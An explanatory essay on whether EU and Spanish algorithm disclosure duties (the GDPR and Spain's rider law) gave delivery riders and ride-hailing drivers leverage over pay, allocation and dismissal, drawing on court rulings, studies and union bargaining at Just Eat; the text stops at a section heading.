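# Did algorithm disclosure duties in platform work give workers leverage?

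## How apps manage workers and what the law makes companies disclose

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or end people's work. Many kinds of employers use it, but delivery and ride-hailing platforms rely on it for almost everything, because their riders and drivers work alone on the street and seldom deal with a human manager. European lawmakers have responded in part by making companies explain the software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given individuals a right to such explanations since 2018. In August 2021, Spain's Royal Decree-Law 9/2021, known as the rider law, gave a similar right to works councils, which employees elect to represent them. People who study platform work disagree about whether either right gave riders and drivers any power over their pay, share of the work or dismissal.

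Spain's platform workforce is fairly small. In 2018, platform work was the main employment of 2.6% of the working-age population, according to a survey cited in *Spain*, a case study of the rider law by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management* (2023), an entry in the EU agency's database of labour laws, puts the number of people the rider law would probably affect at 18,000 to 30,000.

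### One delivery, from order to rating

When a customer orders a meal, the platform's software picks a rider. Platforms rarely publish the rule they use, but *Algorithmic information in the workplace* (Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues, 2022), a guide for Spain's Labour Ministry, gives a deliberately simple example. The software first excludes every rider who is offline, already carrying an order, or more than 1 km from the restaurant. It then scores the others on how close they are and how many hours they were available at times of high demand in the past two weeks, giving each factor equal weight. The rider with the highest total gets the offer, and if that rider declines, it goes to the rider with the next highest.

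An invented example shows how the weights can decide who gets an order. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Ana is 200 metres away and scores 80 for proximity, but she worked few peak hours and scores 30 for availability. Bilal is 700 metres away and scores 30 for proximity, but he worked nearly every peak hour and scores 90 for availability. With equal weights, Ana's total is 55 and Bilal's is 60, so Bilal gets the order even though he is farther away. If the company changed the weights to 60% for proximity and 40% for availability, Ana would get the order, with 60 to Bilal's 54. Neither rider would see the change in weights, and Bilal would notice only that he was getting fewer orders in the evenings.

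Riders have no part in setting the price of the jobs they are offered. In September 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that a rider for the delivery platform Glovo was an employee. According to EU-OSHA, one of the court's reasons was that Glovo alone set the price, the payment method and the rider's pay.

Monitoring starts when the rider accepts an order. Glovo scored its riders through what it called an "excellence system", which measured efficiency partly by delivery time. An official of UGT, one of Spain's two largest unions, told EU-OSHA that this could push riders to speed and have accidents, and that rewarding long availability led some to work more than 60 hours a week. This is a union's account, and nobody measured these effects. Still, the incentive is easy to see in the Ministry's simple rule, under which riders who work peak hours in one fortnight get more orders in the next.

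Customers can rate the rider after a delivery, so they do part of a supervisor's job. The Supreme Court treated Glovo's ratings as a form of control because riders with high scores got preference for incoming work. Riders with low scores have fewer chances to book the hours they want, and the platform may suspend their accounts, which amounts to dismissal. They usually do not know how or why the decision was made and have few ways to appeal.

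A rider may be free to choose hours and refuse orders. The Spanish government wrote in the preamble to *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021* (2021), published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, that this flexibility can be "only apparent" when workers who use it lose future orders, good conditions or the job itself.

### What an individual worker can demand

The GDPR protects riders as people whose data a company processes, whether they are employees or self-employed. This matters because many companies in the trade have denied being employers. Five of the GDPR's articles bear on algorithmic management.

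| GDPR provision | What the worker gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice, without having to ask, of the company's data processing and of any automated decisions | It comes early, when the company collects the data or within about a month of getting them elsewhere |
| Article 15 | On request, a copy of the worker's data and an account of how the company uses them | The copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of other people |
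| Article 20 | Data in a machine-readable format, to keep or to pass to another company | Only data that the worker "provided", and only where the company relies on consent or a contract |
| Article 22 | Protection from decisions that software alone makes and that have legal or similarly significant effects | Exceptions for contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent |

Articles 13 to 15 require a company that makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 to give workers "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Article 22 is the only one of the five that regulates the decision itself. Even when a company can rely on the contract or the worker's consent to automate a decision, the worker may ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

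Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to escape it by putting a person at the end of the process. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that this person must have all the relevant information and the competence and authority to decide differently. Someone who just copies the software's decision does not count. Adding a person late in the process is not enough either. If software picks ten candidates for a job and rejects everyone else, the rejections are automated decisions, however carefully a manager then interviews the ten. The United Kingdom's version of the regulation now contains the same idea. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces the text, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

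The EU's Court of Justice has also read the article broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises, it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. A platform's fraud score might fall under Article 22 by the same reasoning, even if a member of staff closes the account, but a court would have to extend the ruling beyond credit.

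Until February 2025, it was uncertain how much a company had to explain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and showed her a score that implied very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which data it used and how. One suitable method is to tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result. Bilal, for example, might learn that with four fewer peak hours he would have lost the order. Handing over the algorithm does not meet the duty, because few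 people could understand it.

The judges also addressed trade secrets, the usual ground for refusing access. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

These rights may soon change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a position on amending the EU's data rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the GDPR is among the laws affected and that negotiation with the European Parliament comes next. The existing articles therefore still apply. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded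 that the European Commission's original proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

### What a works council can demand

An access request gives one person their own data and an explanation, while Spain's rider law added a right for the workforce as a whole. The government opened talks with the main unions and employers' associations in October 2020, and the parties reached agreement the following March. The resulting decree appeared in May 2021 and took effect on 12 August. Parliament re-enacted it that September as *Ley 12/2021* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021), with the same wording on algorithms. Eurofound describes the law as the first to give workers' representatives access to the parameters of workplace algorithms. The EU's later Platform Work Directive has its own disclosure rules.

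The decree contains two measures. The first presumes that delivery riders are employees and applies only to delivery platforms. The second adds paragraph (d) to Article 64.4 of the Workers' Statute, Spain's basic employment law. This paragraph gives the works council the right to learn from the company the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind any algorithm or artificial intelligence system that affects decisions that may influence working conditions or people's chances of getting and keeping a job. It expressly includes profiling.

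The paragraph is not limited to platforms. A supermarket chain that draws up shifts with software owes its works council the same information as Glovo does. Deputies of the party Vox, who challenged the decree, read it the same way and complained that a general duty on "any company" was "extravagant" in a law about one sector. The Constitutional Court dismissed their challenge in *Sentencia 147/2023* (2023), with four judges dissenting. The case concerned whether the government could legislate by urgent decree, so the court gave no guidance on how much a company has to disclose.

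The right also applies regardless of company size. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, which have no works council, elected personnel delegates hold it, according to the law-firm alliance Ius Laboris. But employees need to have elected someone. Those without representatives have only their individual GDPR rights, and self-employed riders have no works council. For riders, the paragraph on algorithms therefore depends on the presumption of employment in the same decree.

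Where representatives exist, Article 64.4.d covers more decisions than the GDPR does, because the software need only "affect" the decision. A company therefore cannot avoid the duty by having a manager approve each outcome. The right is more limited in other respects. EU-OSHA, drawing on the labour lawyer Adrián Todolí, describes it as passive, general and *ex ante*. The council receives an account of how the system works before it is applied to anyone, but no explanation of why a particular rider lost a shift. The unions also wanted a register of algorithms they could consult if a platform refused to answer, but they did not get one.

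The law's wording left much open to interpretation. Adigital, an association of internet companies whose members include the big delivery platforms, objected that an algorithm has thousands of parameters and that it might be hard to isolate the relevant lines of code. In May 2022 the Labour Ministry published the guide by Galdon Clavell, Todolí and others. The guide only interprets the law, but it turns three abstract nouns into a list of things to ask for.

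Under the guide's interpretation, "parameters" means the variables in the system and the weight of each, such as the 50% for proximity. "Rules and instructions" means everything else that leads from the data to the decision. The two versions of the guide's delivery example show why a council needs both. In the second version, a rider earns the whole availability score by working at least ten peak hours in the fortnight. Proximity and availability still count for half each, but every extra hour improves a rider's chances in the first version, while hours beyond those ten add nothing to the score in the second.

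Galdon Clavell and colleagues hold that a company must also disclose:

- which personnel decisions the software makes or influences, and whether a human being has the authority to depart from its output;
- the product and its supplier, any changes the company has made to it, and whether it is a "black box" or goes on learning while in use;
- the data used to train and validate the system, their quality, and the patterns found in them;
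- the possible consequences for workers, including the effect on equality between women and men.

All of it has to be clear to people without technical knowledge, so a bundle of technical documents will probably not be enough. The company does not have to disclose its source code. This partly answers Adigital's objection, since a council would find the weights much more useful than the code. It also fits the decree's preamble, where the government wrote that information about the effects of algorithms on labour does not call trade secrets into question.

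The law is vague about timing, saying only that information must be given as often as is appropriate. Ius Laboris pointed out that a company could read this as allowing disclosure before, during or after it introduces a system, and recommended disclosing beforehand. The guide is stricter and says companies should inform the council before they first use an algorithm and again before they change any variable, weight or other characteristic. By that standard, a platform that adjusts its software every week would have to notify its council weekly.

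Article 64.4.d gives the council a right to be informed of the change but no power to veto it, and the guide states that companies have no general duty to negotiate over an algorithm. Two other parts of the Workers' Statute require more of companies. Article 64.5, which is older than the rider law, entitles representatives to be consulted on decisions that could significantly change the organisation of work, and to issue a report before the company acts. Under the guide's interpretation, this covers the introduction of any algorithm for managing staff. The company must listen to the representatives but still makes the decision. It must negotiate in good faith when the algorithm is part of something it has to negotiate anyway, such as a collective dismissal or a substantial change to working conditions, though it need not reach an agreement.

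### How information could become leverage

Leverage is the ability to make a company change something it would otherwise have left as it was. A works council that receives a full and honest description of the dispatch software has gained knowledge. It has gained leverage only if it can use that knowledge to get, say, the weight on peak hours reduced against the company's wishes. For a disclosure duty to bring this about, five things have to happen:

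1. The company discloses the information.
2. The recipient can understand the information and check it.
3. The recipient has a forum in which to use it.
4. Refusal costs the company something.
5. The system or the pay changes.

The law helps most with disclosure itself, though a company may still stay silent, answer late or reply in generalities. Checking what the company discloses is harder. Ana can read that proximity counts for half, but she cannot confirm this from her own records, because the result also depended on Bilal's distance and hours. In the Austrian credit case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman could verify her score only with a list of other scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not grant her such a list, and left authorities and courts to decide case by case how far other people's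 data may be shown. Workers can solve part of the problem by pooling the copies of their data that they obtain under Article 15. Article 64.4.d entitles a works council to the rule, but not to the trip records it would need to test that rule.

A forum may be a bargaining table, a labour inspectorate, a data protection authority or a court. Which of these a worker can use depends largely on employment status. Employees with a works council can be consulted and sometimes negotiate through it, while a self-employed driver can complain to the data protection authority or sue.

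A Spanish company that withholds the information from its works council commits a "serious" infringement, for which the fine since October 2021 has been €750 to €7,500, according to Ius Laboris. The representatives can also claim damages. A large platform could easily pay such a fine many times, so any real pressure would have to come from a strike, bad publicity, a heavier penalty under another law, or a judge's order to reinstate someone.

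The last step is the easiest to misread because platforms constantly change their software for their own reasons. A new pay formula that follows a disclosure may have been coming anyway. It counts as leverage only if there is reason to think the company would have kept the old formula if nobody had been able to ask about it.

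## Three answers to whether disclosure gives workers leverage

Supporters of disclosure duties believe workers can get through all five steps, because companies draw part of their power from keeping their rules hidden. Sceptics think the power comes mainly from controlling the work, which a company still does after it has explained its rules. Platforms and employers' associations object that disclosure is expensive, exposes trade secrets and helps people cheat.

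### Hidden rules as a source of power

Todolí Signes (2021), in *Cambios normativos en la digitalización del trabajo*, considers it one of the biggest practical problems with algorithms at work that workers and their representatives may not know they exist, because software is intangible. Workers cannot object to software they don't know about. He calls the duty to disclose algorithms only a first step. Since algorithms can determine working conditions, hiring, promotion and dismissal, he thinks the obvious next step is to bargain over how they work, as unions have always bargained over working conditions. A commentator in Social Europe called the plan for algorithm transparency "ground-breaking", whereas the presumption of employment merely implemented what the Supreme Court had already decided.

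Spain's two largest unions, CCOO and UGT, also stressed that unions need to negotiate the algorithm, or at least know the criteria behind it, in interviews for *Country Report Spain* (2025) by Rodríguez Fernández, Cruces Aguilera and colleagues. They want those criteria to include compliance with labour law and collective agreements, and believe that some existing algorithms clearly don't comply. According to Carmen Villarroel Luque's *Workers vs Algorithms* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), one of the big unions had already asked for more than the rider law gave. Besides the register of algorithms, it wanted a wider right to explanation, rules on liability and a right to audit.

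The Labour Ministry's simple delivery rule shows what a union could do with the criteria. A works council that knows availability at peak times counts for half the score can ask the company to cut that to 30%, or to stop counting after ten hours, whereas one that doesn't know the rule can only complain that riders are working too many evenings. The company may still refuse, but it has to defend a particular number. Unions in Spain can also raise such a demand in collective bargaining, since collective agreements covered 91.8% of employees in 2023, according to Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues.

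The same rule could penalise illness without mentioning it. A rider who is off sick for one week of the fortnight works no peak hours that week, so her availability score falls and equally close colleagues get the orders. She may suspect this, but a council with the variables and weights can demonstrate it. Todolí Signes argues that any analysis of discrimination or health risks has to begin with what the algorithm decides and how closely people supervise it. The training data matter too, because software that learns from biased decisions will repeat them. In 2021 he doubted that Article 64.4.d covered those data, but the Ministry's guide later included them in the duty.

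Disclosure could also help people contest decisions about their own work. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stop getting offers even though their accounts remain open. They can't tell whether the cause is falling demand, clients' preferences, a change in their profile or a decision by the platform. Wang argues that useful records would link changes in ranking to dates, types of job and the work available. A reviewer could then separate the platform's decisions from the other causes without assuming wrongdoing whenever bookings fall. A works council probably cannot demand such records, because Article 64.4.d does not cover individual decisions. Todolí Signes warns that this gap makes it harder to find out whether an algorithm's decisions are arbitrary, but he thinks workers can demand an explanation under the GDPR, either individually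 or through their representatives.

Drivers can also use the information to check their pay. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers in the UK and Europe, helps them get their data from platforms and understand it. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with the organisation and explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* why Uber drivers want such data. Uber pays its British drivers only for the time they spend on trips and on the way to passengers, although the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that working time includes waiting for a request. Suppose a driver earns £120 in ten hours on the app, six of them on trips and pick-ups. She earns £20 an hour by Uber's definition and £12 by the tribunal's, but she can calculate the lower figure only if she has a record of her waiting time. She cannot work out Uber's share of a trip, because the app does not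 show what the passenger paid and Uber bars drivers from asking.

One driver's file can show that her pay fell, but not whether everyone's did. Binns and colleagues add that the way Uber collects and organises the data probably reflects the company's interests. Their solution is to combine many drivers' files and recalculate figures such as hourly pay on terms that drivers and organisers help to choose. Spanish unions have concentrated on the rules instead. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues found that neither the unions nor the employers showed much concern about how platforms collect and process workers' personal data.

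A disclosure duty might change a company's behaviour even when no worker uses the information. Managers who know they will have to explain their rules have a reason to drop any they could not defend, such as a lower score for riders who have been ill. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) compared eight American disclosure systems and found that some companies responded before disclosure began. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their emissions figures. Food companies began to introduce healthier products well before the law required nutritional labels.

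But those managers were worried about market share and reputation. A platform has less to fear from telling its works council, because the council has a duty of secrecy, as Villarroel Luque points out in Verfassungsblog. Deterrence is also hard to prove, since a rule that a company decided not to adopt usually leaves no trace.

### Control of the work

Supporters and sceptics can both draw on *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), a nine-month study of Uber drivers. Rosenblat and Stark collected about 1,350 posts and other items from five online forums and interviewed seven drivers. They concluded that Uber's control over drivers depends on asymmetries of both information and power. A disclosure duty narrows the information gap but may leave the power gap unchanged.

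Uber's fares in Savannah, Georgia, illustrate the difference. In September 2015 the minimum fare there was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver with no more than $3.20 before expenses. Drivers could work this out themselves, but they could not see the passenger's destination in the 15 seconds or so they had to accept a request. A driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained that he might drive for 15 minutes to pick up someone who was going half a mile. Showing him the destination would help only if he could refuse the trip, and Uber required drivers to accept a high proportion of requests, such as 80% or 90%. It would not raise the $3.20 either, because Uber set the rates and its contract allowed drivers to negotiate only a lower fare.

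The same driver read the new terms of service and noticed that Uber's commission on one type of ride had risen from 20% to 28%. He wrote to ask why the company should get an extra 8% when it was doing nothing different, and Uber replied that he would make more money. He had the information and understood it, but he could not drive again until he accepted the terms.

Another driver, near Austin, Texas, did get money back from Uber. The company had cut his pay for a trip by about half because the passenger said he had taken an inefficient route, and it reversed the cut after he sent in dash-cam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn. Evidence can therefore sometimes help a driver correct a single payment, even if it does not help him change the rate. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that people who use drivers' forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than others, so their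 study cannot show how common either outcome was.

Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limitations of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. They criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. A rider, for example, could know the whole dispatch formula and still have no say in how the platform sets it.

Fung and colleagues describe successful disclosure as a cycle in which an organisation releases information, people act on it, and the organisation notices and responds. Their example is Los Angeles County, which adopted a system in 1997 that makes restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

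Labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little impact. Fung and colleagues attribute this partly to workers having few other jobs to choose from and little power to change their working conditions. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere, but a worker who learns that a solvent is dangerous may have to keep using it. Riders and drivers are more like the worker, especially if they depend on one app for most of their income.

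For disclosure to give workers leverage, the company also has to care how they respond. Rosenblat and Stark cite Uber figures showing that just over half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active a little more than a year later. Yet the number of Uber drivers in the United States rose from 160,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2015. A company that can replace drivers this quickly has little reason to change a pay formula because some of them leave.

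Spain's ride-hailing drivers face another obstacle because an intermediary company employs them, while Uber's or Cabify's software organises their work. CCOO negotiators told Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues that this division makes drivers feel even more helpless than other platform workers. Their employer can bargain over wages and hours, but it cannot agree to change a dispatch rule that belongs to Uber.

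Some critics of hidden information recommend remedies other than disclosure. *The Taking Economy*, by a law professor and a technology ethnographer, bases its critique of companies such as Uber on asymmetries of information and power, and proposes updating consumer protection law.

### Disclosure with organisation behind it

Milder sceptics argue that disclosure can help workers who already have an organisation, expert help and some way to penalise a platform for refusing them. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen transparency policies and found that they were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. The policies that grew stronger had strong groups representing the people who used the information, provided content that people could understand, and benefited at least some of the organisations that had to disclose. A platform gains little from telling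 riders how it ranks them, so by this reasoning a duty like Spain's would need especially strong unions behind it.

In the book's account, users also need "the will, capacity, and cognitive tools to improve their choices", according to a passage quoted in The American Prospect. *Transparent to whom?* similarly concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a "critical audience". For employed riders, that audience might be a works council supported by a union's technical staff. Self-employed drivers have to build their own, as Worker Info Exchange has tried to do.

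Drivers need expert help to make sense of their data, which few could analyse alone after a shift. When a driver asks Uber for her data, she typically receives 40 to 45 files, most of them tables from different parts of the company's systems. Binns and colleagues had to clean, convert and join these tables before they could calculate anything useful, and they checked their interpretation of the columns with drivers and organisers.

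Workers also need a remedy when disclosure reveals harm. Villarroel Luque writes in Verfassungsblog that information is the first step towards control, but that in the Spanish law the "next steps are missing". The law creates no special procedure for workers who discover that an algorithm is harming them. They have to rely on ordinary claims for discrimination or breach of employment rights, or on Article 22 of the GDPR.

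Todolí Signes, like the milder sceptics, calls disclosure a first step, but they disagree about what the information would add. He expects it to let a union open negotiations that it could not have started before. A sceptic would answer that a union strong enough to win those negotiations could have obtained the information anyway, and that the law only saved it some trouble. Settling this would require comparing similar unions with and without a legal right to the information, and comparing workers who received it and had a union with those who received it but had none.

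### What companies and employers object to

According to Esade's *Do riders have the right to know the algorithm?*, employers in the talks that led to the rider law resisted the unions' demand by arguing that the algorithm was a trade secret. The argument has some force. Platforms compete on how quickly and cheaply they deliver meals, and they spend money finding out which rules work best. If the algorithm's weights leaked, a rival could use the results without paying for the experiments.

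Esade's article answers that the GDPR already gives workers the right to know the logic of automated decisions, even if the algorithm is a trade secret. The guide's exemption for source code narrows the conflict, and the works council's duty of secrecy reduces the risk of leaks. But secrecy also has drawbacks for workers. Villarroel Luque objects that it hinders research and public debate. In the German credit-scoring cases she describes, courts accepted the algorithm as a trade secret and gave people only its general logic and a description of the parameters, which did not show them how the system had reached its conclusions. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on credit scores requires a fuller explanation, though it still allows some protection for trade secrets.

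Companies also worry that people will game any rule they know. Rosenblat and Stark describe how some drivers experimented with ways to outwit Uber's surge pricing, which temporarily raises fares where demand is high. Drivers also reported that passengers placed their pick-up pin just outside the surge area and then phoned to give their real location. Hiding the destination until a driver accepts the trip can also protect passengers, because some drivers might otherwise refuse to go to certain neighbourhoods.

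The case for secrecy is strongest for rules that detect fraud. If software flags any driver who cancels three trips in an hour, a dishonest driver who knows the threshold can cancel two. The case is weaker for rules on pay and allocation, because what a company calls gaming may be an ordinary response to an incentive. A rider who learns that ten peak hours earn the full availability score, and then works exactly ten, has done what the company asked. Rosenblat and Stark make a similar point about Uber, which advertised the work as entrepreneurship while penalising drivers who chose the better-paid jobs. It told a driver that further complaints about favouring surge trips could lead to deactivation.

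The EU's Platform to Business Regulation, which protects businesses that sell through platforms, already contains a compromise. Wang notes that it requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters but not details that would let people manipulate the results. Wang wants workers and regulators to see the reasons for significant decisions, while clients' information and commercially sensitive details stay private. In the fraud example, a suspended driver might learn which cancelled trips counted against her without learning the threshold. That would probably be enough for her to contest a mistake, but a union would need more information to negotiate the threshold itself.

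Even harmless disclosure costs money, and the guide's demand for notice before every change of weight could make it a constant task. Fung and colleagues favour well-designed transparency, but in *Full Disclosure* they describe companies and public bodies spending millions of dollars on information that is useless, out of date or unintelligible. In their earlier study, they report that total releases of harmful chemicals fell after American manufacturers had to disclose their toxic emissions, but some firms may have substituted unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, and others changed only their estimating methods or definitions. A platform could likewise soften a disclosed rule and get the same result through a bonus scheme that nobody had asked about. These are better reasons to design a duty carefully than to have none. A company that sets its own weights already knows them and can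 list them cheaply. Software that learns its weights from data, and keeps changing them, is harder to describe.

Employers' associations would rather settle such matters in collective agreements. CEOE, Spain's main employers' confederation, told Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues that agreements can adapt to changes in the business faster than legislation. Adigital agreed, as did Just Eat, which signed its own agreement with the unions in 2021. The researchers thought that platforms' interest in bargaining sometimes reflected frustration with "rigid" rules such as the rider law. CEOE and Adigital prefer sector-wide agreements because these put competing companies under the same conditions. Just Eat would like one specifically for delivery platforms.

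Unions also want to bargain, so the disagreement is about whether bargaining can replace a legal duty. It cannot where nobody is willing or able to sign an agreement. Adigital represents Glovo, Just Eat, Uber and Cabify but cannot conclude collective agreements, and Glovo and Just Eat have such different strategies that a joint agreement would be difficult. In the interviews, employers were also cautious about systems for monitoring whether companies keep to their agreements, particularly on wages. A union can also hardly negotiate a criterion it does not know exists. The main employers' associations accepted this point in 2021, when they agreed to the rider law, which includes a duty to disclose.

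### Four points of disagreement

Few of these people made explicit predictions, but their arguments imply different answers to four questions.

| Question | Supporters of disclosure | Sceptics | Companies and employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does usable information arrive? | Yes, if the duty is clear and someone enforces it | Some arrives, but few workers can check it or act on it | Companies produce costly documents of little use, or reveal details that help rivals and cheats |
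| Does a collective right lead to bargaining? | Yes, because representatives now know what to ask for | Only where unions are already strong | Bargaining depends on both sides wanting an agreement, and a fixed duty adds little |
| Do systems change? | Companies alter criteria, correct pay and drop rules they cannot defend | Companies correct single errors but keep their rules on pay and allocation | Companies adapt systems to the business, and forced disclosure makes them easier to game |
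| What causes any change? | Disclosure, or the prospect of it | Employment status, strikes, court orders and fines | Commercial decisions and voluntary agreements |

Whether information is usable depends on what someone wants to do with it. A list of variables without weights might show that a platform counts sick days, but a works council couldn't use it to negotiate how much peak hours should matter. A driver could use a complete pay record to check her hourly earnings, but not to find out why an order went to someone else. A reply from the company is therefore weak evidence for the supporters' case unless workers could use the information in it.

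The milder sceptics and the supporters both expect strong unions to negotiate over algorithms, but they disagree about weaker unions. If works councils that previously had little influence began to negotiate criteria after the rider law took effect, that would support the supporters' view. If agreements appeared only at companies that were already willing to bargain, that would fit the sceptics' and the employers' views equally well.

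It is easier to observe that a platform has changed its system than that the balance of power has shifted. When a platform refunds one driver or reopens one account, it has conceded something that matters a great deal to that person, and this meets the definition of leverage if the platform would otherwise have refused. The sceptics predicted such corrections, but they doubt that workers can use information to change the formula for everyone. It would count strongly against their view if a company raised pay or changed its allocation rule after workers used disclosed information to demand it.

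Even then, disclosure might not be the cause. A platform that starts to employ its riders has to pay them by the hour or at least guarantee a minimum wage, and it may rewrite its dispatch software for that reason alone. Disclosure is a more plausible cause if workers relied on a specific disclosed fact, the company changed the rule they had complained about, and similar companies without a disclosure duty kept theirs. This test would still miss cases where the duty deterred a company from keeping a rule, because workers would never have seen that rule.

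## What Spanish works councils and riders obtained and did with it

Spanish unions came closest to bargaining over an algorithm at the delivery platform Just Eat. The company signed an agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT on 17 December 2021, four months after the rider law took effect. Conditions were favourable because Just Eat accepted that riders were employees and said its compliance with the law set it apart from competitors.

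### A committee that did not start work

Most of the agreement deals with ordinary working conditions, such as a base wage of €8.50 an hour and five days' notice of the weekly schedule, but Article 68 covers algorithms. According to Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues, it obliges Just Eat to give riders' representatives the parameters, data and programming rules of any software that makes decisions affecting working conditions. It names some of the inputs the company must disclose: the type of contract, the contracted hours, riders' schedule preferences and their previous days off. A representative who knew how much weight the software gave to schedule preferences could investigate a rider's complaint that it had ignored her preferences.

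Article 68 also limits what Just Eat may do with the software:

- A human being must oversee the decisions that it makes.
- The company may not feed it data that could lead to violations of fundamental rights, such as a rider's gender or nationality.
- Riders must be told whether they are dealing with a person or a chatbot, and the company may not use a conversation with a chatbot to punish them.

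Article 64.4.d, the rider law's paragraph on algorithms, contains none of these limits. So on paper, the unions at Just Eat got the negotiated rules on algorithm use that supporters of disclosure had hoped for. The law probably helped, because Article 68 builds on the wording of Article 64.4.d. But Just Eat wanted an agreement, so the clauses are weak evidence that the law gave the unions leverage.

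To put the article into practice, the parties agreed to create an algorithm committee with two members from the company and two from the unions. All information about the algorithms would go through this committee, and Just Eat committed to reporting any substantial change in the algorithms.

More than three years later, the committee was not working. In their May 2025 study, Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues write in one chapter that the parties had yet to set it up, and in another that they had set it up but it had not started work. Either way, no joint body had examined Just Eat's software, and the researchers conclude that the parties had barely put the transparency clauses into practice.

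On 14 January 2025 Just Eat signed another agreement with the union federations CCOO, UGT and FETICO. It extended the 2021 terms to the end of 2025, raised base pay by 1.5% and let riders take two Sundays off per quarter. It also set up a "coordination committee for negotiation", whose tasks included creating and launching the algorithm committee. The unions thus secured a pay rise and days off, but still had to negotiate further over the algorithm committee. The study ended too early to show whether the algorithm committee started work later in 2025.

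Union and employer representatives told the researchers that collective bargaining over algorithms was progressing slowly, partly because negotiators put wages and working time first and many lacked the training to negotiate about software. Several current Spanish agreements outside Just Eat provide for similar committees, but these had developed little, even though the main unions and employers' associations had agreed nationally in May 2023 that collective bargaining should set criteria for the use of AI.

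The negotiators' preference for committees may be part of the problem. They told Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues that they would rather refer each question to a joint body because technology changes too fast for fixed clauses. That makes sense if the body meets, but otherwise the unions have neither a rule nor anywhere to negotiate one. A clause capping peak hours at 30% of a rider's score, for example, would go out of date sooner than a committee, but a rider could rely on it the day after the signing.

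Just Eat's representatives could still have used Article 64.4.d to ask for the parameters, because that right doesn't depend on the committee, but they lacked the agreed forum for discussing the answer. Riders in the study said that a person supervises the algorithm that assigns orders, yet they sometimes found the assignments arbitrary. Joint examination of the rules could have shown whether the riders were right.

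### Drivers whose employer does not run the software

The obstacle is greater in ride-hailing, where drivers work for intermediary companies. The two leading intermediaries are Moove Cars, which claims 8,000 employees in Spain working through Uber, and Vecttor, which has more than 3,500 drivers working through Cabify. These companies and their associations sign collective agreements with unions, and the platforms take no part in the agreements.

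Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues examined six such agreements, dating from 2021 to 2025. None mentions the algorithms that assign trips and evaluate drivers, or the collection of drivers' data. The Balearic agreement excludes app-based drivers because the platforms were not operating on the islands when the parties signed it. The other five largely follow a common model.

That model leaves out algorithms but still holds drivers responsible for how they respond to them. Under the 2025 agreement for Andalusia, the intermediary company can punish a driver for refusing trips chosen by Uber's software. Refusing three trips in a month without justification is a minor offence, refusing four to six is a serious one, and refusing seven or more is a very serious one. The agreement gives drivers' representatives no right to know how the software chooses trips.

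Customer ratings create a similar problem. Drivers told the researchers that poor ratings could lead a platform to block them, temporarily or permanently. After a temporary block, the employer has to find the driver other tasks or move her to another platform. If the block is permanent and the employer works with only one platform, the employer dismisses her on the ground that she has become unable to do the job. Uber has then effectively ended her employment, although it is not her employer. She can challenge the dismissal, but her employer did not make the decision to block her.

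Article 64.4.d helps these drivers less than it helps riders at Just Eat. It obliges "the company" to inform its works council, and for a Moove Cars driver that company is Moove Cars. Since the article covers any algorithm that affects decisions about working conditions, the council could argue that it includes Uber's. But Moove Cars can pass on only what Uber has told it, so if Uber doesn't share the dispatch weights, Moove Cars can truthfully reply that it doesn't have them.

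Uber's absence from bargaining only partly explains the silence on algorithms. A union could still ask an intermediary company to obtain certain information from Uber, or to stop treating refused trips as misconduct when the driver could not see the destination. But drivers' representatives have had more immediate concerns. CCOO declined to sign the Madrid agreement because it considered the wages too low and objected to the working-time rules. It wants a national framework agreement for all app-based drivers, but talks on one were on hold in February 2025.

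### Riders without a works council

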